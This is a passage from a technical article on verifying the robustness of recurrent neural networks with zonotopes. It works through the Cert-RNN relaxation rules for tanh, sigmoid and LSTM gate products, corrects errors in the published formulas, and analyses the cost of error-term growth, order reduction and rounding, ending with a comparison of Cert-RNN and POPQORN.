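A verifier can therefore halve the pre-activation, apply the tanh rule, halve the result and add ½. The slope is then a quarter of the tanh slope on the halved interval, and the new error is half the tanh error. For tanh on [−4, 0], the chord rule gave a slope of 0.2498 and a new error of 0.2685, so for a sigmoid on [−8, 0] it gives a slope of 0.0625 and a new error of 0.134.

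The verifier can also work with the sigmoid directly. DeepZ's formula stays the same, with σ in place of tanh and σ(x)(1 − σ(x)) as the slope of the curve. For the chord rule, the verifier needs the points where the curve's slope equals a. *PaRoT* (2020), a framework for training robust networks, finds them without a numerical search. With Y = e^(−x), the condition becomes the quadratic equation

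a + (2a − 1)Y + aY² = 0,

and each solution Y gives a point of tangency x = −ln Y. For tanh the corresponding points are ±artanh(√(1 − a)). These rules cover a gate on its own, but not its product with another uncertain value.

### Du and colleagues' example

The example network reads a single frame. Its starting hidden state is zero, so W_h has no effect. The weights are

W_x = (0, 2; 1, −1), b = (0, 1), W_y = the identity matrix, b_y = (0, 1),

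where the semicolon separates the two rows of W_x. If the frame is (x1, x2), the scores are

y1 = tanh(2x2)

y2 = tanh(x1 − x2 + 1) + 1.

For the input (1, −1) the pre-activations are −2 and 3 and the scores are −0.964 and 1.995, so the network predicts the second class. Du and colleagues then let both coordinates move by up to ε = 1. The perturbed frame is (1 + e₁, −1 + e₂), and the pre-activations become

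−2 + 2e₂, with range [−4, 0]

3 + e₁ − e₂, with range [1, 5].

The first case is worked above. For the second, the chord has slope 0.0596. The lower line passes through both ends of the curve and has intercept 0.7020. The upper line touches the curve at x = 2.088 and has intercept 0.8453. The new error is therefore 0.0717, and the midpoint of the intercepts is 0.7737.

The printed calculation leaves out the midpoints. It multiplies −2 + 2e₂ by 0.2498 and adds 0.2685e₃, and it multiplies 3 + e₁ − e₂ by 0.0596 and adds 0.0717e₄. After the output layer, this gives [−1.2677, 0.2685] for the first score and [0.9879, 1.3697] for the second. The second interval is wrong, because the second score is 1.995 for the unperturbed input and can range from 1.762 to 2.000, entirely above this interval.

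The first interval contains every value of the first score, but the zonotope behind it is also unsound. For the unperturbed input, e₂ is 0 and the printed expression allows only values between −0.768 and −0.231, but the actual score is −0.964. The interval is wide enough only because other values of e₂ happen to cover the scores that this range misses.

With the midpoints added to the centres, the hidden state is

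h1 = −0.7682 + 0.4997e₂ + 0.2685e₃

h2 = 0.9524 + 0.0596e₁ − 0.0596e₂ + 0.0717e₄,

and y1 = h1, y2 = h2 + 1. The three sets of bounds compare as follows, where the last column is the lowest second score minus the highest first score:

| Calculation | First score | Second score | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cert-RNN as printed | [−1.268, 0.269] | [0.988, 1.370] | 0.719 |
| Cert-RNN with the midpoints | [−1.536, 0] | [1.762, 2.143] | 1.762 |
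| Box | [−0.999, 0] | [1.762, 2.000] | 1.762 |

The input is still certified, and by a larger margin than in the printed version. This agreement is luck, because omitting the midpoints can also produce a false certificate. If the first entry of b_y is 2.98 instead of 0, the scores for the input (1, −1) are 2.016 and 1.995, so the network predicts the first class. For the permitted input (2, −2), the scores are 1.981 and 2.000, so the prediction changes. Yet the formula without midpoints gives a lower bound of 1.712 on the first score and an upper bound of 1.370 on the second, which falsely certifies that the first class always wins. With the midpoints, these bounds are 1.444 and 2.143, and the check correctly fails.

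The mistake is probably only in the write-up, because a program with this error would go wrong even at ε = 0. Both lines would then be the tangent at the pre-activation, and for a pre-activation of 3 the program would compute 0.030 instead of tanh(3) = 0.995. A programmer would probably notice that the verifier could not reproduce the network's own scores. However, the mistake appears in the paper's general formula for the output zonotope as well as in the example, and Du and colleagues repeat the formula in their slides. Tianyu Du and Shouling Ji also co-wrote the later paper by Zhang and colleagues, which restates Cert-RNN's tanh rule with the midpoint included.

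### What the box gains now and loses later

Once the calculation is corrected, the box gives a tighter range than the zonotope for both scores. The box's ranges are exact, because tanh is an increasing function and each pre-activation in this network reaches both ends of its interval. The zonotope's range is about 54% too wide for the first score and about 60% too wide for the second.

Neither excess affects the certificate. The smallest true margin is 1.762, at the input (0, 0), where the first pre-activation is highest and the second is lowest. Both chords meet the curve at those ends, so the zonotope's bound is exact there, as is the box's. The excess lies entirely on the other side, where the first score is low and the second is high. A verifier could remove it by keeping a box alongside the zonotope, as Zhang and colleagues do.

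The zonotope's ranges are wider, but it keeps e₂ in both hidden units, with opposite signs. If a further time step adds h1 and h2, the e₂ terms partly cancel, leaving 0.4401e₂, whereas a box adds the two half-widths in full. At ε = 1 this cancellation doesn't make up for the new errors. The zonotope gives [−0.656, 1.024] for h1 + h2, while the box gives [−0.238, 1.000] and the true range is about [−0.009, 0.995]. The errors are large because each pre-activation varies over an interval of width 4, much of it on the flat part of the tanh curve, and a straight line approximates the curve poorly over that interval.

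With ε = 0.1, the zonotope becomes slightly tighter than the box, with a half-width for h1 + h2 of 0.0161 compared with 0.0165. The new errors have shrunk roughly with the square of ε, while the terms that can cancel have shrunk much less. The gain is still small because h2 hardly responds to e₂, so there is little to cancel.

The gain is much larger when two hidden units depend on the input in nearly the same way. Take again the network in which both rows of W_h are (0.6, −0.6) and each component of h(1) has radius 0.1. At step 2 both pre-activations are 0.06e₁ − 0.06e₂, with range [−0.12, 0.12]. The chord rule turns them into

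u = 0.0597e₁ − 0.0597e₂ + 0.00022e₃

v = 0.0597e₁ − 0.0597e₂ + 0.00022e₄.

The box is again slightly tighter at this point, with a radius of 0.1194 for each unit compared with the zonotope's 0.1196. At step 3 the network computes 0.6(u − v). The e₁ and e₂ terms cancel completely, and only the two new errors remain:

0.00013e₃ − 0.00013e₄.

The zonotope's radius for this pre-activation is 0.00026, and the box's is 0.143, more than 500 times as large. The true value is zero, so the 0.00026 comes entirely from giving each tanh its own error term. DeepZ's slope leaves a new error of 0.0011 in each unit at step 2, so its radius at step 3 is 0.0014. That is about a hundredth of the box's radius but five times the chord rule's, even though DeepZ's range was exact one step earlier.

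## One LSTM cell and the products of its gates

Write p_f, p_i, p_g and p_o for the pre-activations of an LSTM's forget gate, input gate, candidate and output gate. A zonotope passes through the cell in this order:

1. Four weighted sums of h(t−1) and x(t) give p_f, p_i, p_g and p_o.
2. The first product is σ(p_f) ⊙ c(t−1).
3. The second product is σ(p_i) ⊙ tanh(p_g).
4. Their sum is c(t).
5. The third product is h(t) = σ(p_o) ⊙ tanh(c(t)).

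Steps 1 and 4 are exact, so only the three products loosen the bounds. The verifier must represent h(t−1) and c(t−1) in one zonotope with shared error terms, because both depend on the same earlier perturbations. At the first perturbed frame, c(t−1) is a fixed vector, so step 2 needs only the sigmoid rule. From the next frame on, both factors of every product are uncertain.

### Why a product of two zonotopes is not a zonotope

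If x = 1 + 0.2e₁ and y = 0.3e₂, their product is 0.3e₂ + 0.06e₁e₂. The term e₁e₂ is not linear, so it cannot appear in a zonotope.

If x = e₁ and y = e₂, the points (x, y, xy) form a saddle-shaped surface, which is not a zonotope. A zonotope contains the midpoint of any two of its points. This surface contains (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 1) but not their midpoint, (0, 0, 1), because 0 × 0 is 0.

Polynomial zonotopes allow products of error terms, so they can represent the result exactly. *Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024) states as a proposition that exact multiplication rules exist for polynomial zonotopes, while the rules for ordinary zonotopes are inexact. However, exact multiplication makes the representation grow quickly. In the expansion given in *Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Set Propagation* (2026), factors with h₁ and h₂ generators give a product with h₁ +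 h₂ + h₁h₂ terms. Two factors with 100 generators each would give 10,200 terms, and an LSTM multiplies again within the same time step.

An ordinary zonotope moves the quadratic part into a new error. Let m_x and m_y be the midpoints of the two intervals. Then

xy = m_y x + m_x y − m_x m_y + (x − m_x)(y − m_y).

Everything before the last term is linear in x and y, so it keeps their error terms. The last term is at most the product of the two half-widths, or w_x w_y/4 if the intervals have widths w_x and w_y. In the first example, the formula gives 0.3e₂ + 0.06e₃. *A zonotopic framework for functional abstractions* (2009) already includes multiplication among its formal operations on zonotopes. The documentation for boundlab, a current software library, gives the same formula.

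### The coarse rule

Du and colleagues give two rules for σ(p) tanh(q). The coarse one, which they call Cert-RNN-Pre, first encloses the sigmoid and the tanh separately between parallel lines, and then multiplies the two zonotopes. Their Theorem 4.1 covers the multiplication. With x for the sigmoid and y for the tanh, its two planes are

m_y x + m_x y − m_x m_y ± w_x w_y/4,

which is the midpoint formula again.

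No other pair of parallel planes over the same rectangle has a smaller new error. Adding the values of xy at two opposite corners and subtracting the values at the other two gives w_x w_y. Subtracting any plane Ax + By from xy first doesn't change this result, because the plane's contributions cancel. After that subtraction, all four corner values lie between the intercepts C1 and C2, so the result can't exceed 2(C2 − C1). The new error, (C2 − C1)/2, is therefore at least w_x w_y/4.

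Verifiers that don't need parallel planes can choose from more bounds on xy. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a family of lower planes and a family of upper planes, all with the same average distance from the surface. They tune the choice of planes to the margin they want to prove. A zonotope can't do this because it needs parallel planes, and the midpoint planes are the only parallel pair in those families.

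Transformers also need products of uncertain values, because their attention layers take dot products. In *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) introduce a zonotope rule for the dot product, which their verifier DeepT uses. The nearest LSTM equivalent is the coarse rule, since queries and keys are weighted sums, with no sigmoid or tanh to absorb into the product. Bonaert and colleagues report average certified radii 28 times larger than the previous state of the art. Huang and colleagues, however, write that DeepT improves on the backsubstitution method of Shi and colleagues (2020) only in efficiency, not in verification results. The two statements probably refer to different versions of Shi and colleagues' method, a fast one and a slower, more precise one.

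### The direct rule for two non-negative ranges

The finer rule, Theorem 4.2, skips the separate activations. It treats σ(p) tanh(q) as one curved surface over the rectangle of possible p and q, and encloses that surface between two parallel planes:

Ap + Bq + C1 ≤ σ(p) tanh(q) ≤ Ap + Bq + C2.

Suppose p lies in [l_p, u_p] and q in [l_q, u_q], with neither range going below zero. Du and colleagues join opposite corners of the surface by two straight lines and choose the slopes that make the planes parallel to both:

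A = (σ(u_p) − σ(l_p)) (tanh(u_q) + tanh(l_q)) / (2(u_p − l_p))

B = (σ(u_p) + σ(l_p)) (tanh(u_q) − tanh(l_q)) / (2(u_q − l_q)).

A is also the average of the surface's slopes along the two edges where q is constant, and B the average along the other two edges. The lower plane passes through the corners (l_p, u_q) and (u_p, l_q), so

C1 = σ(l_p) tanh(u_q) − A l_p − B u_q.

This plane is sound because both the sigmoid and the tanh bend downwards for positive arguments. Along any line across the rectangle parallel to an axis, the gap between surface and plane is therefore smallest at one end, so over the whole rectangle it is smallest at a corner. The gap is zero at two corners and positive at the other two.

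The upper intercept C2 is the largest value of σ(p) tanh(q) − Ap − Bq on the rectangle. For p and q both in [0, 1], the corner values of the surface are 0, 0, 0.381 and 0.557, which give A = 0.0880, B = 0.4688 and C1 = −0.0880. The maximum, at p = 1 and q = 0.69, gives C2 = 0.0257. The new error is (0.0257 + 0.0880)/2 = 0.0568.

In the published table, C2 is instead computed from the point where the upper plane is tangent to the surface, on the assumption that the surface is concave. In this example, the only point inside the square where the slopes match is (0.144, 0.370), which is a saddle point. Using it gives C2 = 0.0036 and puts the upper plane 0.022 below the surface at (1, 0.69), so a verifier that followed the table would be unsound here. The surface is concave further from zero, for instance when both ranges are [1, 2], and there an interior point of tangency does give the maximum.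 A program should compute the maximum over the whole rectangle, including its edges.

For comparison, the coarse rule encloses the two activations on [0, 1] as follows, with p = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and q = 0.5 + 0.5e₂:

σ(p) = 0.6191 + 0.1155e₁ + 0.0035e₃

tanh(q) = 0.4217 + 0.3808e₂ + 0.0409e₄.

The product of the sigmoid and the tanh has three sources of new error. The sigmoid's error contributes 0.4217 × 0.0035 = 0.0015, the tanh's contributes 0.6191 × 0.0409 = 0.0253, and the product of the two half-widths adds 0.0502, for a total of 0.0770.

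| Rule | Centre | Coefficient of e₁ | Coefficient of e₂ | New error | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0.2784 | 0 | 0 | 0.2784 | [0, 0.557] |
| Coarse | 0.2610 | 0.0487 | 0.2357 | 0.0770 | [−0.100, 0.622] |
| Direct | 0.2472 | 0.0440 | 0.2344 | 0.0568 | [−0.088, 0.582] |

The box's range is again exact. Part of the coarse rule's error comes from its tanh zonotope, which reaches 0.843 although tanh(1) is only 0.762, so the multiplication step allows for values that the network cannot produce. Trimming the two intervals to their true endpoints would reduce the error to 0.0705.

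Du and colleagues say the direct rule is better because the coarse rule triples the amount of error in this product. The coarse rule does triple the number of new error terms, but their total size is 35% larger in the example. The number matters less than it seems, because an LSTM uses each activation in only one product. All three terms therefore enter the same variable, and a program can add their coefficients into one new error term without loss. Still, the direct rule certified a larger average radius than the coarse rule on all nine LSTMs on which Du and colleagues ran both.

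The direct rule doesn't reach the smallest possible new error either. Slopes of 0.102 and 0.483 reduce the error for this square to 0.052, and by the corner argument it can't be below 0.044.

### The other eight cases

The sigmoid and the tanh both switch from convex to concave at zero, so Du and colleagues distinguish nine cases by the signs of p and q.

| Range of p (gate) | q never negative | q never positive | q of either sign |
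|---|---|---|---|
| Never negative | Slopes from the two diagonals | Mirror image | Gate slope A = 0 |
| Never positive | Five alternative constructions | Mirror image | Gate slope A = 0 |
| Either sign | Slopes from the two lowest edges | Mirror image | Gate slope A = 0 |

The mirror images work because tanh(−q) = −tanh(q), so changing the sign of q turns the surface upside down. For negative p, the sigmoid bends upwards while the tanh still bends downwards, so the gap between the surface and a plane need not be smallest at a corner. Each of the five constructions takes the slopes of its planes from a different edge or tangent, then shifts the planes until they no longer cross the surface.

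When p can take either sign and q is never negative, A is the slope along the edge q = l_q and B is the slope along the edge p = l_p. The table seems to have the two intercepts swapped in this case. For p in [−1, 1] and q in [0, 1], it gives the upper plane 0.205q, which is only 0.205 at the corner p = q = 1, below the product's value of 0.557. The accompanying proof has the intercepts the other way round, which is correct.

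The last column of the table costs the most correlation. If q can take either sign, the rule sets A = 0 and

B = min{σ(u_p) tanh(u_q) − σ(l_p) tanh(l_q), σ(l_p) tanh(u_q) − σ(u_p) tanh(l_q)} / (u_q − l_q).

The planes then no longer depend on p, and the new error includes the gate's entire effect on the product. With p in [0, 1], extending the range of q even slightly, from [0, 1] to [−0.01, 1], raises the new error from 0.057 to 0.091 and reduces the gate's coefficient from 0.044 to zero. Keeping the old slopes and recomputing only the intercepts would give a new error of 0.058.

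The zero slope gives a tighter range. On [−0.01, 1] it gives [−0.007, 0.563], close to the true [−0.007, 0.557], whereas the old slopes give [−0.095, 0.582]. The choice is again between DeepZ's slope and the chord, but this time Du and colleagues choose something close to DeepZ's slope, although their stated aim is still the smallest new error.

### The forget gate and the old cell state

Step 2 of the cell multiplies a sigmoid, σ(p), by a value c that has no activation of its own. The surface c σ(p) is simpler because it is linear in c. A plane that lies above the surface along the edges c = l_c and c = u_c also lies above it everywhere in between, and the same holds for a plane below it. As the proof of Theorem 4.3 shows, the verifier can therefore choose any slopes for the planes and find their intercepts by checking two curves of one variable.

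For a cell state of one sign, the slopes in the published table contain tanh, a function that doesn't occur in this product. They match the formulas for σ(p) tanh(q), so they look like a copying error. Taken literally, they would still be sound, but useless. With c and p both in [0, 1] the new error would be 0.44, more than the 0.37 of a plain box. Averaging the slopes of opposite edges, as in the direct rule, gives

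A = (σ(l_p) + σ(u_p))/2

B = (l_c + u_c)(σ(u_p) − σ(l_p)) / (2(u_p − l_p)),

where A now multiplies the cell state and B the gate's pre-activation. On [0, 1] these are 0.616 and 0.116, and the new error is 0.058, the smallest that the corner argument permits.

If the old cell state can take either sign, the rule again sets the gate's slope to zero. For c in [−0.1, 1] and p in [0, 1], this gives a new error of 0.116, compared with 0.064 for the averaged slopes. But the rule's range, [−0.073, 0.731], is exact, while the averaged slopes give [−0.177, 0.731].

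### One whole step

The three products can now be put together for a cell with one unit. Suppose the weighted sums give

p_f = p_i = 0.5 + 0.5e₁

p_g = p_o = 0.5 + 0.5e₂,

and the old cell state is 0.5 + 0.5e₃. With the averaged slopes for the forget gate and the direct rule for the input gate, the two products are

σ(p_f) c(t−1) = 0.3078 + 0.0578e₁ + 0.3078e₃ + 0.0578e₄

σ(p_i) tanh(p_g) = 0.2472 + 0.0440e₁ + 0.2344e₂ + 0.0568e₅,

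and the new cell state is their sum:

c(t) = 0.5550 + 0.1018e₁ + 0.2344e₂ + 0.3078e₃ + 0.0578e₄ + 0.0568e₅.

Here the two e₁ terms add up because both gates open together. If the input gate closed as the forget gate opened, with p_i = 0.5 − 0.5e₁, the two terms would almost cancel and leave 0.0138e₁. A box would give the same result in both cases.

In this zonotope, c(t) ranges over [−0.204, 1.314], although the true cell state stays between 0 and 1.288. Because the zonotope allows a negative argument for the tanh in step 5, the printed rule switches to its zero-slope case, and the output gate's dependence on e₂ disappears from the result. The new error in h(t) is 0.125.

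A verifier that also tracked a box could rule out negative values of c(t), because the box's range for it is exactly [0, 1.288]. It could then use the diagonal slopes, with a new error of 0.079. The coefficient of e₂ in h(t) would be 0.146 instead of 0.090, giving later weighted sums a larger e₂ term to cancel.

### Factors that depend on the same perturbation

All of these rules fit their planes over a rectangle. For convenience, Du and colleagues first enclose the joint zonotope of the two inputs in the smallest rectangle that contains it, so they lose the relation between the inputs when multiplying them. That relation is often strong in an LSTM because all four pre-activations are weighted sums of the same hidden state and frame.

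In the extreme case, p and q both equal 0.5 + 0.5e₁, so only the diagonal of the square is reachable. Along it, σ(p) tanh(q) stays within 0.009 of a straight line with the direct rule's combined slope, A + B = 0.557. The rule still adds a new error of 0.057, more than six times that deviation, because its planes must also bound the surface at unreachable corners such as (1, 0).

For the coarse rule there is a partial remedy. If the two factors have coefficients aᵢ and bᵢ for the same error term eᵢ, the quadratic part of their product contains aᵢbᵢeᵢ². Because a square is never negative, the verifier can move half of aᵢbᵢ into the centre and keep only the other half as error. It can also add the two coefficients of each mixed term eᵢeⱼ before taking absolute values. The new error from the quadratic part becomes

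½ Σᵢ |aᵢbᵢ| + Σᵢ<ⱼ |aᵢbⱼ + aⱼbᵢ|,

which never exceeds the product of the half-widths. In the example with p = q, this reduces the coarse rule's new error from 0.077 to 0.055, slightly below the direct rule's. The number of terms grows with the square of the number of error terms, however. For 1,000 of them, each product requires about 500,000 coefficients, while the two half-widths require only 2,000 absolute values.

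Separate treatment of the products causes a further loss, which is easiest to see in a GRU. Zhang and colleagues write its update as

h(t) = (1 − z(t)) ⊙ n(t) + z(t) ⊙ h(t−1),

where one gate z(t) mixes a new candidate n(t) with the old hidden state. Suppose n(t) and h(t−1) are the same uncertain number, 0.5 + 0.5e₁, and the gate's pre-activation is 0.5 + 0.5e₂. The result is then n(t), whatever the gate does. A verifier that encloses the two products separately, with averaged slopes, does cancel the e₂ terms, but it keeps two new errors of 0.058 each. Rewriting the update as n(t) + z(t) ⊙ (h(t−1) − n(t)) leaves a single product, one of whose factors is exactly zero, and the error vanishes. The LSTM update can't be shortened in this way, because the forget gate and the input gate have separate weights.

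## A long sequence: how the zonotope grows and what that costs

Every nonlinear operation adds error terms to the zonotope, and none of the rules so far removes any, so over a long sequence these terms come to dominate the computation. For example, one of the vanilla RNNs that Du and colleagues test has 32 hidden units and detects malicious web addresses, reading one character at a time. The addresses average 48 characters, and the embedding covers 144 different characters. Suppose that each frame therefore has 144 coordinates, and that an attacker can change only the first frame.

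### Counting the error terms

The first frame introduces 144 error terms, one for each coordinate. Each step then adds 32 more, one for the tanh of each hidden unit, so the hidden state contains 144 + 32t error terms after step t and 1,680 after 48 steps. If the attacker changes a later frame instead, the total is smaller, because the hidden state is known exactly up to that frame. If the attacker can change all 48 frames, each step adds 176 error terms and the total is 8,448.

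A tanh adds its error term however small ε is. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so it needs a new error term only if its pre-activation can take either sign, as Athavale and colleagues explain. A larger ε makes this happen more often, and Singh and colleagues find that DeepZ slows down on ReLU networks as ε grows.

An LSTM cell applies three sigmoids and two tanhs, and performs three multiplications. If the verifier relaxes each operation separately, every unit adds eight error terms per step. The direct product rules reduce this to three, one for each product.

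The errors of the forget-gate product and the input-gate product affect later variables only through the same component of c(t), so the verifier can merge them without loss, like the three errors of the coarse rule. In the example cell above, 0.0578e₄ and 0.0568e₅ become 0.1146e₆. That leaves two new error terms per unit, one for the cell state and one for the hidden state. The eight terms from separate relaxation also merge into two, since five enter the cell state and three enter the hidden state.

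### Storage and arithmetic

With n hidden units and q error terms, the generator matrix has nq coefficients. Multiplying it by W_h takes n²q multiplications. A box stores one radius per unit and multiplies |W_h| by the radius vector, which takes n² multiplications. The zonotope takes q times as many because each error term has its own vector to multiply by W_h.

If the first frame has p coordinates, step t starts with p + n(t − 1) error terms. Adding up steps 2 to T gives

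n²p(T − 1) + n³T(T − 1)/2

multiplications by the recurrent weights. The second term grows with the square of the sequence length. In the example the sum is 43.9 million, compared with 48,128 for the box radii. Doubling the sequence to 96 steps raises the zonotope's count to 163 million, 3.7 times as many, while the box's count only doubles.

| Network and enclosure | New error terms per step | Error terms after 48 steps | Radii or coefficients stored | Multiplications |
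|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla RNN, box | none | none | 32 | 0.05 million |
| Vanilla RNN, zonotope | 32 | 1,680 | 53,760 | 44 million |
| LSTM, box | none | none | 64 | 0.19 million |
| LSTM, separate relaxation | 256 | 12,432 | 795,648 | 1,211 million |
| LSTM, direct rules | 96 | 4,752 | 304,128 | 471 million |
| LSTM, merged terms | 64 | 3,216 | 205,824 | 323 million |

The LSTM rows cover both the hidden state and the cell state. They leave out a small reduction at the first step, where the old cell state is still fixed. Every enclosure also needs a centre, which adds the same amount to each.

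*Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff, 2026) gives a matching estimate for feedforward networks. Propagating a zonotope through κ layers of at most n neurons takes time proportional to n²qκ, where q grows with the total number of neurons. A recurrent network that reads T frames behaves like a network with T layers, so the estimate becomes n³T². The paper gives the same order for backsubstitution.

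A single pass still uses little memory. In double precision, the 53,760 coefficients take up 430 kilobytes, and even the largest LSTM zonotope in the table needs only 6.4 megabytes. The search for a certified radius multiplies the work, because Du and colleagues' algorithm tries 12 values of ε for every frame. Perturbing each of the 48 frames in turn takes 770 million multiplications per value of ε, or 9.2 billion for one web address. This total grows with the cube of the sequence length.

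Memory becomes a constraint when a program handles many inputs at once or keeps the zonotope of every step for training. Zhang and colleagues use word embeddings with 300 coordinates for their vanilla RNNs but only 50 for LSTMs and GRUs, because of limited GPU memory. For a 23-word review in which every word can change, the smaller embeddings produce 1,150 input error terms instead of 6,900.

### Order reduction

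A verifier can stop the growth by replacing the zonotope with a slightly larger one that has fewer generators. The order of a zonotope is the number of generators divided by the number of variables, so the vanilla RNN's last hidden state has order 1,680/32 = 52.5. Kopetzki, Schürmann and Althoff note in *Methods for Order Reduction of Zonotopes* that the amount of computation zonotope algorithms need depends strongly on the order. Control theorists therefore have various methods for reducing the order.

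A common one is Girard's, from 2005. *Orthogonal Transformations for Efficient Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) describes it as follows, for n variables and a target order ρ:

1. Rank the generators by length, the square root of the sum of their squared coefficients.
2. Keep the ρn − n longest.
3. For each variable, add up the absolute values of its coefficients in all the other generators.
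4. Replace those other generators with a box that has these sums as its radii. The box needs n generators, each with a new error term that enters only one variable.

The result is sound because the box contains every combination of the generators it replaces. For an example, take two hidden units with six error terms:

u = 0.40e₁ + 0.20e₂ + 0.10e₃ + 0.05e₄ + 0.03e₅ + 0.02e₆

v = 0.30e₁ + 0.20e₂ + 0.05e₃ + 0.05e₄ + 0.04e₅ − 0.01e₆

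The generators are already in order of length. If the verifier keeps the first two, the other four add up to 0.20 for u and 0.15 for v, and the reduced zonotope is

u = 0.40e₁ + 0.20e₂ + 0.20e₇

v = 0.30e₁ + 0.20e₂ + 0.15e₈.

The radii of u and v are still 0.80 and 0.65. But the radius of u − v has risen from 0.19 to 0.45, because e₇ and e₈ can't cancel.

| Generators kept | Generators after reduction | Area | Radius of u − v |
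|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 6 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.60 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 2 | 2.08 | 1.45 |

The last row is the ordinary box, and keeping more generators moves the result from the box towards the full zonotope. Girard's method also misses that the generators of e₂ and e₄ are parallel here. The verifier could merge them without losing precision, as in the LSTM cell, which would leave five generators and keep the radius of u − v at 0.19.

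Later methods replace the surplus generators with shapes other than an upright box. The PCA method uses a box rotated to line up with the main directions of the generators it replaces. With two generators kept, this reduces the radius of u − v from 0.45 to 0.255 but slightly increases the radii of u and v, to 0.834 and 0.685.

Scott's method reduces the number of generators without adding a box. It selects as many generators as there are variables, writes each surplus generator as a combination of the selected ones, and lengthens those to compensate. If it selects the first two generators in the example and absorbs the other four, the selected two become (0.76, 0.57) and (0.52, 0.52). The radius of u − v is then exactly 0.19, but the radius of u rises from 0.80 to 1.28.

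The best choice depends on what the network computes next. *RAZeR* (Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner, 2026) therefore estimates, for each surplus generator, how much boxing and absorption would each widen the result of the next linear map, and picks the one that widens it less. On eleven reachability problems, its final enclosures were tighter than those from the older methods in almost all cases, and its running time was about 10% longer on average.

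None of those problems involved a recurrent network, but the idea looks well suited to one because W_h is known in advance. A ranking by length ignores how W_h combines a generator's coefficients. Suppose both rows of W_h are again (0.6, −0.6). Boxing the generator of e₂, which is (0.20, 0.20), adds 0.24 to the radius of each pre-activation, because the contributions of its two coefficients would otherwise cancel. Boxing the generator of e₆, which is (0.02, −0.01), adds nothing.

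### What folding away old error terms loses

Each tanh adds a new error to only one hidden unit, so boxing that error right away loses nothing. The next multiplication by W_h spreads the error over many units, and boxing it after that discards the relation between those units.

In the two-unit tanh network from earlier, the old terms e₁ and e₂ cancel at step 3. The radius at step 3 stays at 0.00026 if the verifier boxes only the new errors at step 2, but it is 0.144 if the verifier boxes the old terms too.

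The precision lost by boxing also depends on the step. In the rotating example, u and v share no error term at even steps, so boxing them then loses no precision. Boxing them once at an odd step doubles the radius at every later even step.

In many networks the coefficients of old error terms shrink over time, and a verifier can then merge those terms with little loss of precision. In an LSTM, however, a forget gate close to 1 can preserve an early perturbation in the cell state almost unchanged, so the verifier can't safely choose which terms to merge by age. It also has to reduce the hidden state and the cell state together, so that they still share error terms afterwards. Trapiello and colleagues recommend keeping the most significant error terms under their original labels, so that the verifier can still track the dependence in later operations.

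Fingerhut and colleagues ran the closest test of these losses in a recurrent setting. They trained feedforward networks to predict the next state of a system of two water tanks, then fed each prediction back in as the next input. After every time step, they reduced the zonotope to order 20 with Girard's method. For three-layer networks, the enclosure was 4.3 times as large as the sampled set of states after 33 steps. For eight-layer networks, its median size passed a million after 11 steps, even though the sampled states were converging.

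They then repeated the eight-layer test with orders from 10 to 200. Raising the order from 20 to 200 made the enclosure about ten times smaller after 20 steps, but did not change the median step at which it became 100 times too large. Most of the looseness therefore seems to come from the activation functions, and keeping more generators would not have prevented the blow-up.

The loss from reduction can be very small. *Robust explicit model predictive control for hybrid linear systems with parameter uncertainties* (2023) reports an average volume error of 0.67% on a pendulum model for both Girard's method and PCA. The tanks and the pendulum have far fewer variables than a hidden state with 32 units, so they may understate the loss there.

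### What the published recurrent verifiers do

Cert-RNN, as Du and colleagues describe it, has no reduction step, so it carries every error term to the output layer. Zhang and colleagues' tanh rule adds one error term per unit and also removes none. According to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), neural network verifiers in practice limit the number of generators by occasionally projecting some out.

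Omitting order reduction is reasonable at the sequence lengths these papers test. Suppose the verifier limited the zonotope for the example's vanilla RNN to order 20, or 640 error terms. Once it reached the limit, each step would raise the number to 672, and the verifier would keep 608 and box the other 64 into 32. Over 48 steps, this would reduce the multiplications only from 43.9 million to 27.1 million. Over 1,000 steps, it would reduce them from 16.5 billion to 0.65 billion, because the number of multiplications would grow in proportion to the length instead of its square. Reduction would help mainly with long recordings or streams of sensor data.

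### Rounding

All these bounds assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. If rounding makes the lower bound on a margin slightly too high, the verifier can certify an input that isn't robust. The network's scores also contain rounding errors, which can depend on the order in which the hardware adds the terms of a weighted sum.

Singh and colleagues handle both problems in DeepZ by storing every coefficient as a small interval. The program rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, and adds error values to cover different orders of addition. They point out that Fast-Lin, a feedforward verifier they compare with DeepZ, is not sound in floating-point arithmetic.

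Interval coefficients double the storage. To avoid this in a recurrent network, one could bound the total rounding error in each pre-activation, multiply that bound by the slope, and add the result to the new error from that unit's tanh. Accounting for rounding would then add no error terms.

When a program adds up 1,680 absolute values to find a radius, the relative rounding error is at most about 2 × 10⁻¹³ in double precision, but it can reach about 10⁻⁴ in single precision. These errors matter more when searching for a certified radius, because the search raises ε until the lower bound on the margin is almost zero. Du and colleagues describe no control of rounding, so strictly speaking their radii are proven only for exact arithmetic. Errors of this size would hardly change the average radii they report, but they could invalidate the certificate for an individual input.

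## Cert-RNN against POPQORN: certified radii and running times

In 2021, Du and colleagues ran the largest comparison yet published between a zonotope verifier and a competing method on recurrent networks. They tested Cert-RNN on 23 trained networks and compared it with POPQORN, Ko and colleagues' verifier from 2019. Cert-RNN certified a larger average radius on all 20 networks for which both have results, and it was many times faster on LSTMs. Du and colleagues did not include Prover, which Ryou and colleagues presented in 2020 and Lin and colleagues still ranked as the state of the art in 2025.

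### Networks and inputs

Seventeen of the networks classify handwritten digits. In a name such as LSTM-7-32, the 7 is the number of frames and the 32 is the number of hidden units. Du and colleagues call the 7 the number of layers, but they also note that RNN-2-32 reads two frames of 392 coordinates, each half of a 28-by-28 image. They describe the data as pen strokes, although this frame size suggests images cut into strips. If so, an LSTM-1 network would read the whole image in one frame, with no recurrence.

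The other six networks are a vanilla RNN and an LSTM, each with 32 hidden units, for each of three text tasks:

- Film reviews, which the network classes as positive or negative. The test reviews average 22 words.
- Online comments, which it classes as toxic or normal. They average 34 words.
- Web addresses, which it classes as malicious or harmless. They average 48 characters.

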